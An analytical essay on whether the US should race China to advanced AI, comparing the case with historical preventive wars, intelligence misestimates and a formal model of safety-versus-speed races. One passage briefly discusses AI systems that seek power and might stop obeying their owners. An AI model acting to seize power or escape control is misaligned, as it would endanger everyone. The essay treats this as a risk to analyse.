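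In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the comparable R1 four months later. In January 2026 the research group Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. America's advantage in computing power looked larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in the large clusters it identified and China about 15 per cent, though it estimated that those clusters held only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total capacity.

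These estimates may understate the American lead today, because they predate most of METR's evidence and the model comparison covers only public models. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies keep stronger models for their own use and run them with far more computing power than customers can. But Chinese labs can automate research too. If both sides speed up equally, the gap in months stays the same and the gap in ability widens. If chips become the bottleneck, the American advantage in computing power should count for more until China builds or buys enough chips.

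Even seven months is much less than the two years Aschenbrenner wants. If a country with a seven-month lead stopped for six months to check its systems, it would have a one-month lead left.

If an American company slows down for six months, China gains time but no American chips or engineers. Germany, by contrast, gained the Czech forts and the Škoda works after the Munich agreement of 1938. The American loss is therefore easier to reverse, and part of it disappears if China slows down too.

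Theft can also shrink a lead in AI, whether or not the leader hurries. The leader can still use a stolen model, so theft strengthens the rival without weakening the leader, whereas losing an ally's weapons to the enemy does both. But theft can narrow the gap suddenly. Aschenbrenner warned that a country that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with fewer precautions. If the leader has poor security, racing ahead may therefore help its rival more than waiting would, because the rival could steal a more valuable model. The thief would still need computing power to run many copies, so theft would close less of the gap if chips were the bottleneck.

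Gaining time helps only if somebody uses it. A leader could use it to check whether its systems are safe, guard its models, or build defences against AI-assisted attacks. Aschenbrenner calls using time for safety checks "cashing in" part of the lead, but nothing obliges a company or government to do so. Miles Brundage, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, argues that commercial rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached a conclusion. So even the best outside study of a leading company does not show how much of its lead goes to safety.

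Some preparations are cheap and do not depend on winning a race. Guests on 80,000 Hours want nuclear states to search their command systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, and want nuclear experts and AI researchers to start talking to each other. Like the fighter orders that the Air Ministry placed before Munich, this work would be useful whether the danger arrived next year or in ten years. It would also make a rival less afraid of losing its deterrent, if the rival did the same.

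The act-early argument leaves out allies more often than any other part of the balance. Companies in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. These partnerships favour the United States now, but that advantage could weaken if Washington treated its allies as bystanders in an American project, China learned to make its own equipment, or a crisis over Taiwan stopped production. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make such a crisis more likely to end in war. Aschenbrenner wants a coalition of democracies to hold the lead, so his own argument favours spending time on allies as well as on data centres.

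The tests do not show that time favours China, nor do they clearly show that it favours the United States. The United States seems to be ahead in models and further ahead in computing power, and AI-assisted research may be widening its lead. A theft could quickly remove much of that advantage, and a short lead leaves little time for safety work. This supports better security and closer work with allies, whether or not one believes there is a race. It only weakly supports drastic action against a rival, which would require knowing that a particular year was the last good one in which to act.

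### When the danger comes from the technology

The comparison with 1938 leaves out the danger of losing control of the technology itself, which Britain did not face with its Spitfires. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI systems that seek power for themselves would emerge by 2043. If such systems are a real possibility, a year of progress can make the leader stronger against its rival while making it less safe from its own technology. Both countries could then gain from the same delay, provided they used it to learn how to control the systems. When Ismay asked whether Britain or Germany would gain more from waiting, this kind of shared gain was not possible.

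This danger also weakens the case for racing to dominance. To overturn nuclear deterrence, an AI would have to be capable enough to defeat untested countermeasures while staying under its owners' control. Fearon argues that if we assume AI could have any power we can imagine, racing to get it first stops making sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He prefers to ask what AI could not do, such as predict the result of a coin toss that a general makes in private.

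Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right that Fearon's list of countermeasures cannot rule out an attack that no human has thought of. But the winner of the race would face the same uncertainty, because it would be trusting an AI whose methods it could not understand to disarm a nuclear power and then keep taking orders.

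## Mistaken estimates of a rival's progress

Comparing two rivals' prospects is useful only if each side's strength is roughly known. In 1938 British ministers wrongly believed that the Luftwaffe could deliver a knockout blow. The United States later made bigger mistakes about its rivals. It raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, whose project had stalled, feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq had already destroyed.

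### The German atomic bomb

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, had already worked out that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt. As evidence of German interest, it mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. (The main mine was in the Sudetenland, so Germany owed it to the Munich agreement.)

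The fear was reasonable, because Germany had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and its army had set up a uranium programme in 1939. But in June 1942 the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years. He concluded that it would come too late for the war and that Germany could not spare the materials and workers. After that, German research continued on a small scale. That summer the US Army took over the American project, which at its peak used about 0.4 per cent of national income.

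The Americans did not learn for certain how little progress Germany had made towards a bomb until November 1944, when a scientific team following the Allied armies found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the Manhattan Project had other purposes, and it did not slow down. In May 1943 the committee in charge had already leaned towards Japan as the first target, partly because it expected the Japanese to learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking over he had regarded Russia as the enemy. Many scientists wanted to end the war with Japan or to find out whether the bomb would work.

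Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter. He is the only scientist known to have resigned for that reason, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

Overestimating Germany's progress brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by years, since the United States would have found it harder to justify the cost in peacetime. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*). Starting the project was still defensible on the evidence of 1941, because a German monopoly would have been a disaster and nobody could rule it out. It is harder to defend the lack of any plan for what to do if the German threat disappeared.

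### The missile gap

The fear of a Soviet lead in missiles grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At an air show in Moscow in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new long-range Bison bombers. US Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many, and the intelligence agencies soon predicted that it could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. Economists at the CIA found the flaw in the estimate, according to a chapter by Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The Air Force had assumed that the Moscow factory built Bisons in batches of ten, but the tail numbers in the photographs ended only in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, so the batches were of five.

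The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. American intelligence agencies dropped their bomber forecast and predicted in November that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan argues that the agencies just reused the number 500 from their bomber forecast. It came from American calculations of what the Soviet Union would need to destroy its targets in the United States, and analysts assumed that the Soviet Union intended to destroy them.

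That same month Eisenhower received *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), usually called the Gaither Report. The Security Resources Panel, the outside experts who wrote it, warned that the threat "may become critical in 1959 or early 1960", when Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. They advised raising the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. "The next two years seem to us critical," they wrote, and they warned that failing to act at once would carry an unacceptable risk. On Soviet aims, they said only that they had found no evidence to refute the view that the Soviet Union was expansionist, which put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted it.

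By the summer of 1958, the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, knew that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. He concluded that the CIA was missing tests or hiding them, and took this claim to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who was preparing to run for president. A committee investigated and found no evidence for it. Most likely, Lanphier's sources in the Air Force had counted tests of shorter-range missiles. The CIA took several more months to accept that the forecast of Soviet ICBM progress was wrong.

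In February 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The CIA's estimate was in between. Later that year the agencies conceded, in a *National Intelligence Estimate* that the State Department has since published, that they had "no direct evidence" of how fast the Soviet Union was building ICBMs. Spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so finding no missiles there did not rule out missiles elsewhere. Air Force officers claimed that the Soviet Union was hiding them in barns and monasteries.

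Satellites settled the matter, and the first successful one, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights together. In June 1961 the agencies still disagreed so much that the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1961) included separate positions from the State Department, the Air Force, and the Army and Navy. In September they agreed on a range of 10 to 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), with only the Air Force dissenting, at about 50. The famous figure of four missiles comes from the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, not from that estimate. Ellsberg, a RAND analyst at the time, wrote that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs at a single site, Plesetsk, against about forty American ones.

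According to the September estimate, the number was low because the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and the Soviet Union had decided to wait for a better one. The Americans had been wrong about the date and the weapon, but the Soviet Union was still dangerous. The agencies believed that it still wanted several hundred ICBMs, and they were confident that 250 to 300 shorter-range launchers already threatened Europe and other nearby regions.

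The United States built more than 1,000 ICBMs in the 1960s, and made many of the decisions to do so after the missile gap had disappeared. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained that the Soviet Union could have expanded its force quickly in 1961, and that a planner has to prepare for the worst plausible case. He said the United States would not have needed so many weapons if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also thought the later Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

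### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. The main physical evidence that the programme had restarted was a purchase of aluminium tubes, which Energy Department experts thought were for ordinary rockets. Claims about mobile biological laboratories came largely from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing them.

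United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites without finding stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that there was no sign of a revived nuclear programme. American officials took the failure to find weapons as evidence that Iraq was hiding them, much as Lanphier had explained away the missing missile tests. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March.

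The American-led search after the war found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year. Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart these programmes once sanctions ended, and had wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. About 4,500 American soldiers died in the war and the fighting that followed, along with well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

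Robert Jervis, who studied the case in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), thought that the analysts' conclusions were plausible given Iraq's past behaviour and that their real fault was overconfidence. He also doubted that better intelligence would have stopped the war. Bush's advisers had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam, but the alleged weapons were the public case for acting early, and winning support in Congress would have been much harder without them.

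### Why the errors tend towards alarm

Secrecy is the most obvious cause. A government that hides everything also hides its weaknesses, so outsiders fill the gaps with assumptions. Secrecy can also keep good information from people on the same side. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the yearly estimates to contractors, including RAND. Kaplan describes how RAND's analysts, trying to be cautious, tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 or 250 missiles. They did not know that the Army and Navy expected about 50.

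Planners also have good reason to prepare for threats that probably do not exist. Suppose a country would lose 10 units by ignoring a real threat and 1 unit by taking a precaution that removes it. The precaution is worth taking if the chance that the threat is real is above 10 per cent, so planners who follow this rule will often prepare for threats that turn out not to exist. That is sensible when the precaution is dispersing bombers to more airfields. But if the only remedy is a war that would lose the country 5 units, the threat has to be more likely than not to justify it. Planners can reasonably use the worst plausible case to decide on precautions, but the same estimate may also end up being used to justify an attack, for which it is a poor basis.

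Some people also stood to gain from a Soviet threat. A large Soviet missile force would have justified a large American one, and so more money for the Air Force and more orders for Convair. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest estimates, which were closest to the truth. McNamara did not think that anyone had set out to mislead. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he said that the Air Force had misread scarce data. He may well be right, since people can be biased by their interests without lying. It was also awkward for the CIA to abandon an estimate it had endorsed for years when it had no other to replace it.

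Finally, rivals may bluff about their progress. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in February 1959 he announced mass production. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact that June. Bluffing can be rational in Fearon's bargaining model, but it can also provoke a rival into arming or attacking, as both Khrushchev and Saddam found.

### When governments underestimated a rival

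In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably get an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and could not get one before mid-1950. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. The Americans had not allowed enough for what spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed to Moscow, and many of them thought Soviet industry too backward to build a bomb. The head of naval intelligence's work on the Soviet bomb, who had worked on the American one, refused for years to believe that the test had happened. This gave other agencies reason to distrust the Navy's low missile estimates, which later turned out to be good.

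After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much larger than Western governments had suspected. Analysts who remembered this underestimate were less willing to give Saddam the benefit of the doubt in 2002.

The Soviet missile buildup also surprised the Americans. In March 1963 US intelligence agencies saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons, according to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). A few years later Soviet construction sped up. *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, a newspaper report from the time, describes how McNamara dropped his forecast of a continued three- or four-to-one US lead and promised only a "substantial" one. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

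Because these estimates erred in both directions, halving every alarming one would not correct the bias. The overestimates mostly involved hostile rivals that boasted or were suspected of hiding something. The underestimates came more often from contempt for a rival's technical ability or ignorance of what it had stolen. Americans who fear China's ambitions but doubt its engineers could make both kinds of mistake at once.

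### How much of a rival's AI progress is visible

Computing power is the easiest part of an AI programme to estimate from outside. Satellites can help to measure the buildings, cooling equipment and electricity use of large data centres, and chip companies report their sales. But the survey by Pilz and colleagues missed most of the world's capacity, and even a complete list would not show whether a given cluster was serving customers or training a new model.

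Better algorithms are much harder to detect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. An analyst could look for similar gaps in publishing today, but AI companies also withhold research to protect their business, so a missing paper is weak evidence of a secret advance. A company's released models show only the minimum it can do.

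A rival's purpose is even harder to judge. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has distinctive facilities that outsiders can watch, while civilian and military AI are often identical. A Chinese data centre built for online shopping might look the same from space as one built for a race to superintelligence.

Even after weeks inside Anthropic, METR's staff were uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence, as were the company's own researchers. Anthropic had a fair reason to redact so much of it, since details showing a rival how fast the company is moving might also help that rival catch up. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had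 already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a developer can be wrong about its own progress, a foreign intelligence service will probably do worse.

### Whether better information makes a race safer

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments may misjudge each other. She therefore thinks a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to build a dangerous technology, which offers a way to test part of her argument.

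Each state has a research capability x, drawn at random from a known range, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins the race is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead in performance matters. The winner uses the technology, and s is the probability that it does so without a disaster, which would hurt both states equally. A further number, enmity, measures how much a state minds its rival winning safely. At 1, that is as bad for it as a disaster.

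Suppose that, in the model, enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and the better performer always wins. A state with a capability of 1.2 that does not know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. If it learns that the rival is at 1.1, it cuts safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If it learns that the rival is at 0.2, it can take every precaution and still win.

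Averaged over all possible pairs of states, the chance of disaster in this example is 33 per cent when each state knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when each also knows its rival's. If neither knows even its own capability, neither cuts safety. These results depend on a small lead being decisive. As luck matters more, openness becomes safer than secrecy, because states that learn they are close in capability have less to gain from taking risks.

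Kreps's hopes for transparency are therefore most plausible if the race is not very decisive or the sides are far apart. Anyone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a lead of months could be decisive should worry about what two close rivals would do if each could see the other's progress clearly.

The model leaves out the kind of mistake that caused the missile gap, however. Its states may be uncertain, but they are right about the range of possibilities. Now suppose that the state at 1.2 is sure its rival is at 1.1 when the rival is really at 0.2. It will run a 90 per cent risk of disaster to win a race that it could have won with no risk. Correcting an error like that is worth a great deal, even if the race is decisive. (Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of secrecy and suggest that the Soviet Union built slowly because it knew it was ahead. The September 1961 estimate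 gives a better reason, which is that its first missile was a poor weapon.)

Before acting on an alarming estimate, a government could write down what it would expect to see if the estimate were true. In 1958, Lanphier knew how many tests a real Soviet programme would need, but when they did not appear, he questioned the count of tests rather than his belief in the programme. An all-out Chinese effort to reach superintelligence would need huge data centres, the power to run them and large stocks of advanced chips, and it would probably take well-known researchers away from public work. If few of these signs appeared by a date chosen in advance, the government should lower its estimate. This check would work badly for a small team with a much better algorithm, which might need no new buildings.

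## Wars begun to stop a rival's rise

A government can judge its rival correctly, win the first battles and still end up worse off, because other states may join the war and a beaten rival may rebuild. Fearon's two-state model leaves out these risks. In the example built on it, where the leader's chance of winning was about to fall from 0.6 to 0.3, war was worth 0.5 a year to the leader and peace on the best terms the rival would honour was worth 0.46. If a third state might join the rival and cut the leader's chance of winning to 0.2, peace becomes the better choice once that intervention is more than 10 per cent likely. If the rival would take as much as it could from the leader, so that peace is worth only 0.28, intervention has to be more than 55 per cent likely for peace to be better.

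*Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone, 2016) describes two occasions when Bismarck refused a war that his generals expected to win. The first was in 1875, when France had recovered quickly from its defeat by Germany four years earlier and was reorganising its army. Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, chief of the German general staff, calculated that the reform would add 144,000 French soldiers, and that a French war of revenge in 1877 would kill 100,000 more Germans than a war fought soon. In April a Berlin newspaper suggested that Germany might have to attack.

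The mere talk of a German attack on France alarmed Britain. Queen Victoria compared Bismarck to Napoleon, and Benjamin Disraeli, the prime minister, told his foreign secretary to explore an alliance with Russia to contain Germany. Bismarck wrote in his memoirs that an actual attack might have united Russia, Austria and England against him. He wrote them after losing office, when he had reason to look wiser than his successors, and historians still argue over whether he encouraged the newspaper article himself to frighten France. But he also opposed a preventive war in 1887, when Moltke and his deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, asked for a winter attack on Russia. Bismarck agreed that the danger was growing and did not dispute that Germany could win. He objected that victory would leave Germany between two defeated powers, France and Russia, both wanting revenge.

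### Germany in 1914

Bismarck left office in 1890, and within four years France and Russia had made the alliance he had worked to prevent. The German general staff responded with the Schlieffen Plan, under which most of the army would defeat France in about six weeks while Russia was still assembling its forces. The plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly, but by 1914 Russia had a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by more than a third by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways towards the German border. German planners feared that by then most of the Russian army could reach the frontier within 18 days of mobilising, only a few days later than their own.

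*Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914* (Moran, 2002) follows the effect on German thinking. The younger Moltke wanted war soon as early as December 1912, but in early 1913 he told his Austrian counterpart that Germany would struggle to "find an effective slogan" for one. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot the heir to the Austrian throne. When the German ambassador in Vienna reported that he was advising the Austrians against hasty steps, the Kaiser wrote "Now or never!" in the margin. Germany then promised to support Austria against Serbia even if Russia intervened. In 1918 the former chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense". The generals had told him that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

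Historians disagree about how much this explains. The Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders were trying to dominate Europe. He accepted that they wanted to strike before their enemies grew too strong, but denied that they acted out of fear. His evidence included the December 1912 meeting and a list of war aims that the chancellor's office drew up in September 1914, which included annexations and a customs union under German control. His critics reply that the list was written after the war began, and that an admiral who attended the 1912 meeting wrote in his diary that almost nothing came of it. Copeland thinks fear of Russia was the main motive, and that German leaders deliberately brought about a major war and manoeuvred Russia into looking like the aggressor.

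Moran thinks Germany wanted a confrontation in the Balkans that would break up the Franco-Russian alliance, and accepted the risk of a European war to get it. No other power was seeking war with Germany, and German leaders knew that. Germany stood to lose the use of the Schlieffen Plan, and with it much of its freedom to threaten others. This fits Fearon's reading of 1914.

John Vasquez applies a stricter test in *Was the First World War a preventive war?*. He would call the war preventive only if prevention was the primary cause and any others were clearly subordinate, and he looks to Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia for another explanation. Marc Trachtenberg accepts the label, but according to a review by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians and security scholars, he finds similar reasoning among Russian and French leaders. If he is right, the preventive motive does not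 show that Germany was mainly to blame.

The German evidence shows a strong preventive motive, above all in the general staff, but not that this motive was enough by itself to cause the war. Moltke had held the same view for at least eighteen months while Germany stayed at peace.

Levy also asks why Russia confronted Germany in 1914 when it could have waited until its army was ready. Part of the answer is that Russia had backed down in earlier Balkan crises, and its ministers believed that another retreat would only encourage Germany. A front-runner that plans to exploit its advantage therefore cannot assume that a rising rival will back down while it is still growing stronger.

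Germany defeated Russia, and in March 1918 the Bolshevik government signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, giving up Poland, Ukraine, Finland and the Baltic provinces. If Germany had fought only Russia, the war would have been a success. But the Schlieffen Plan required Germany to invade neutral Belgium, which brought Britain in at once. Italy, nominally Germany's ally, joined the other side in 1915, and the United States did so in 1917. Germany signed an armistice eight months after Brest-Litovsk, by which time roughly two million of its soldiers had died. The victors took about 13 per cent of its European territory and all its colonies, and limited its army to 100,000 men.

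If Germany had stayed at peace, a stronger Russia would probably have got its way more often in the Balkans. But Germany could have changed its war plan. The elder Moltke had intended to stay on the defensive against France in a two-front war, while his successors acted as though Germany could not be secure without their offensive plan. The trenches of 1914–18 showed how well an army could hold ground with machine guns and artillery.

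### Japan in 1904 and 1941

Some preventive wars have gone much better. Levy points out that in 1904 Japan feared Russian power in East Asia because of the Trans-Siberian railway, a growing Pacific fleet and new fortifications at Port Arthur. Japan attacked that February and won. It had prepared for the reaction of other states two years earlier by allying with Britain, which promised to fight if another power joined Russia. France, Russia's ally, stayed out. President Theodore Roosevelt helped negotiate peace in 1905, and Japan kept its main gains for forty years.

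In 1941 Japan had no such protection. It had been fighting in China for four years and imported more than 90 per cent of its oil. According to CIMSEC, which publishes on naval affairs, Japan used over 32 million barrels a year and had a stockpile of about 54 million, including 29 million held by the navy. The United States supplied about 80 per cent of the imported oil, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*.

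In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, within reach of the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and American oil shipments stopped within days. Britain and the Dutch imposed similar measures. Japan's stockpile, together with the roughly 3 million barrels of synthetic fuel it made each year, would have lasted about 22 months at the 1941 rate of use. An army study earlier that year had estimated two years.

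The balance at sea was also moving against Japan. In 1940 Congress had ordered the US Navy to expand by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners put their fleet at about 70 per cent of American strength at the end of 1941, and expected it to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval general staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without a dangerous operation. In November 1941 Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, told a conference attended by the emperor that Japan would be a third-class nation in two or three years if it did nothing.

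Copeland sees Japan's attack as a desperate preventive war whose causes went back to the trade barriers of the Depression. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder argues that Japan's army and navy each wanted its own expansion, and that the bargains between them committed the country to more enemies than it could handle. The two explanations are compatible, since Japan was short of oil partly because its army would not leave China.

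When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, the American economy was more than five times as large as Japan's and made over ten times as much steel. In August of that year, a Japanese government institute simulated the war and reported to ministers that Japan would lose. Tojo, then war minister, replied that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either. Japan planned to cripple the American fleet, seize the oil fields, and defend a ring of islands until the Americans tired of the war and negotiated. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who devised the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow.

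According to *The Descent to Pearl Harbor*, the army's study made a basic error by measuring Japan's material strength without comparing it with the enemy's. The study also warned that Japan could not continue the war if it lost too much shipping, but concluded that Japan would "manage by one means or another". American submarines later sank most of the Japanese merchant fleet.

In August 1941 the House of Representatives extended conscription by 203 votes to 202. On 8 December, the day after Pearl Harbor, it voted for war by 388 to 1. Had Japan attacked only British and Dutch colonies, Congress might not have agreed to fight, although Roosevelt had privately promised Britain support. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) concludes that the Japanese underestimated how united and determined an angry American public would be.

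The forecast of Japan's naval decline was, if anything, too optimistic, because it was based on the ships the United States had ordered in peacetime. During the war American shipyards built more than a hundred aircraft carriers of all sizes, while Japan built fewer than twenty. In August 1945 the Soviet Union joined the United States, China and the British Commonwealth in the war against Japan and took back southern Sakhalin, which Russia had lost in 1905. The war, which Japan had begun to save its empire, killed about three million Japanese and ended that empire.

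### The oil embargo as an early move

The Americans were also trying to stop a rival's expansion, and they hoped to do it without fighting. They had increased the pressure in steps, ending their commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940 and restricting sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal later that year. Roosevelt put Germany first and knew his forces could not yet fight in two oceans, so he wanted to delay war with Japan as long as possible. On 5 November 1941 the heads of the army and navy were still asking him for a few more months to reinforce the Philippines.

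The embargo made that delay harder to get. Japanese army and navy planners had concluded in April that Japan should go to war if the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off its supplies. Japan already faced a naval decline over several years, but after the embargo it also used up about 2.4 million barrels of oil it could not replace during each month of talks, so a government inclined to fight had little reason to keep talking.

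Historians disagree about what Roosevelt intended. Some think he meant to let a limited amount of oil through, and that officials enforced the freeze more strictly than he had planned. Lehmann (2009) concludes that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of American policy since the First World War. Robert Butow, writing in Prologue, the magazine of the US National Archives, finds no support in the records for the claim that Roosevelt goaded Japan into attacking so that he could enter the war in Europe. Lehmann and Butow could both be right, because a president can cut off a rival's oil on purpose and still expect it to back down. Record finds that the Americans overestimated sanctions as a deterrent and underestimated how much fear and honour influenced Japanese decisions.

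The embargo had a military benefit, because it stopped the Japanese navy from filling its tanks with American oil. Japan's leaders had agreed on 2 July, before the freeze, to advance southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States, so the embargo probably hastened a war that was already likely and left Japan weaker in it. It was poorly designed to prevent war, because the Americans would lift it only if Japan gave up much of what it had conquered. Even if Japan had agreed, nothing would have stopped Washington from cutting off the oil again.

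American limits on chip sales to China have a similar purpose to the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, but they work more slowly. Japan's navy was using up its oil, whereas China can keep using the chips it has and learn to make better ones, so it does not face a date on which its data centres will stop. The comparison would be closer if China's leaders came to believe that a few more months without new chips would put them permanently at America's mercy.

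### Israel and the Sinai campaign of 1956

In September 1955 Egypt announced that it was buying Soviet weapons through Czechoslovakia, including hundreds of tanks and aircraft. Israeli leaders already believed that a second round of the 1948 war was inevitable. In a 2001 study, Levy and Joseph Gochal argue that this belief strengthened the case for attacking before Egypt could use its new arms, as did Israel's initial failure to get comparable weapons from France or the United States. Yet in December 1955 the Israeli cabinet rejected Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion's proposal to open the Straits of Tiran by force.

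France began to send Israel tanks and jets the following year, which should have reduced Israel's fear of decline. But in July 1956 Egypt's president, Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, and Britain and France began looking for a way to overthrow him. They made a secret plan with Israel. Israel attacked on 29 October, British and French aircraft joined in two days later, and their troops landed on 5 November (Golani, 2010, *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*). This timing suggests that allies mattered at least as much as the arms balance. Levy uses the war to show that prevention can be a necessary cause without being the only one. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) goes further, tracing the war to an economic crisis after mass immigration and to a coalition of Ben-Gurion, party bosses and the army, each with its own reasons for wanting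 to fight.

Again the attackers misjudged a third party. Eisenhower, who had not been told of the plan, used financial pressure to make Britain withdraw, and Israel gave up the Sinai by March 1957 under the threat of sanctions. Israel gained a United Nations force on the border and about ten years of open shipping through the Straits. But Nasser became more popular in the Arab world, the Soviet Union replaced the weapons he had lost, and in May 1967 he expelled the peacekeepers. An essay in Quillette (2026) counts 1956 among three wars that Israel planned in order to rearrange the region, all with results considerably different from what the planners expected.

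### How often fear of decline leads to war

*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (Schweller, 1992) argues that democracies do not wage preventive war on states of similar strength, while declining authoritarian leaders have preferred such wars. Democracies instead come to terms with a rising rival, find allies or build up their own forces. The 2003 invasion of Iraq does not contradict this claim, because Iraq was much weaker than the United States. Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign is a harder case, since Egypt was Israel's most powerful neighbour. Schweller's defenders could answer that Israel attacked alongside two great powers and was hardly a dominant state in decline.

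One exception would refute the claim that democracies never start preventive wars, but it would leave open whether they do so less often than other states. There are also few cases. If only ten democracies had ever faced decline relative to a rival, and each had a one in six chance of attacking, there would be about a 16 per cent chance that none attacked.

In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) used a measurable definition of the preventive motive to count how often it was present when wars broke out and to estimate its effect on the probability of war. The motive was frequently present, but it had no consistent effect.

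These findings are easy to reconcile. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 pairs of states include a state in decline, and that four wars break out among those 400 pairs and six among the other 600. The rate of war is 1 per cent in both groups, so decline has made no difference. But a historian who studied only the ten wars would find decline in 40 per cent of them and might think it a major cause.

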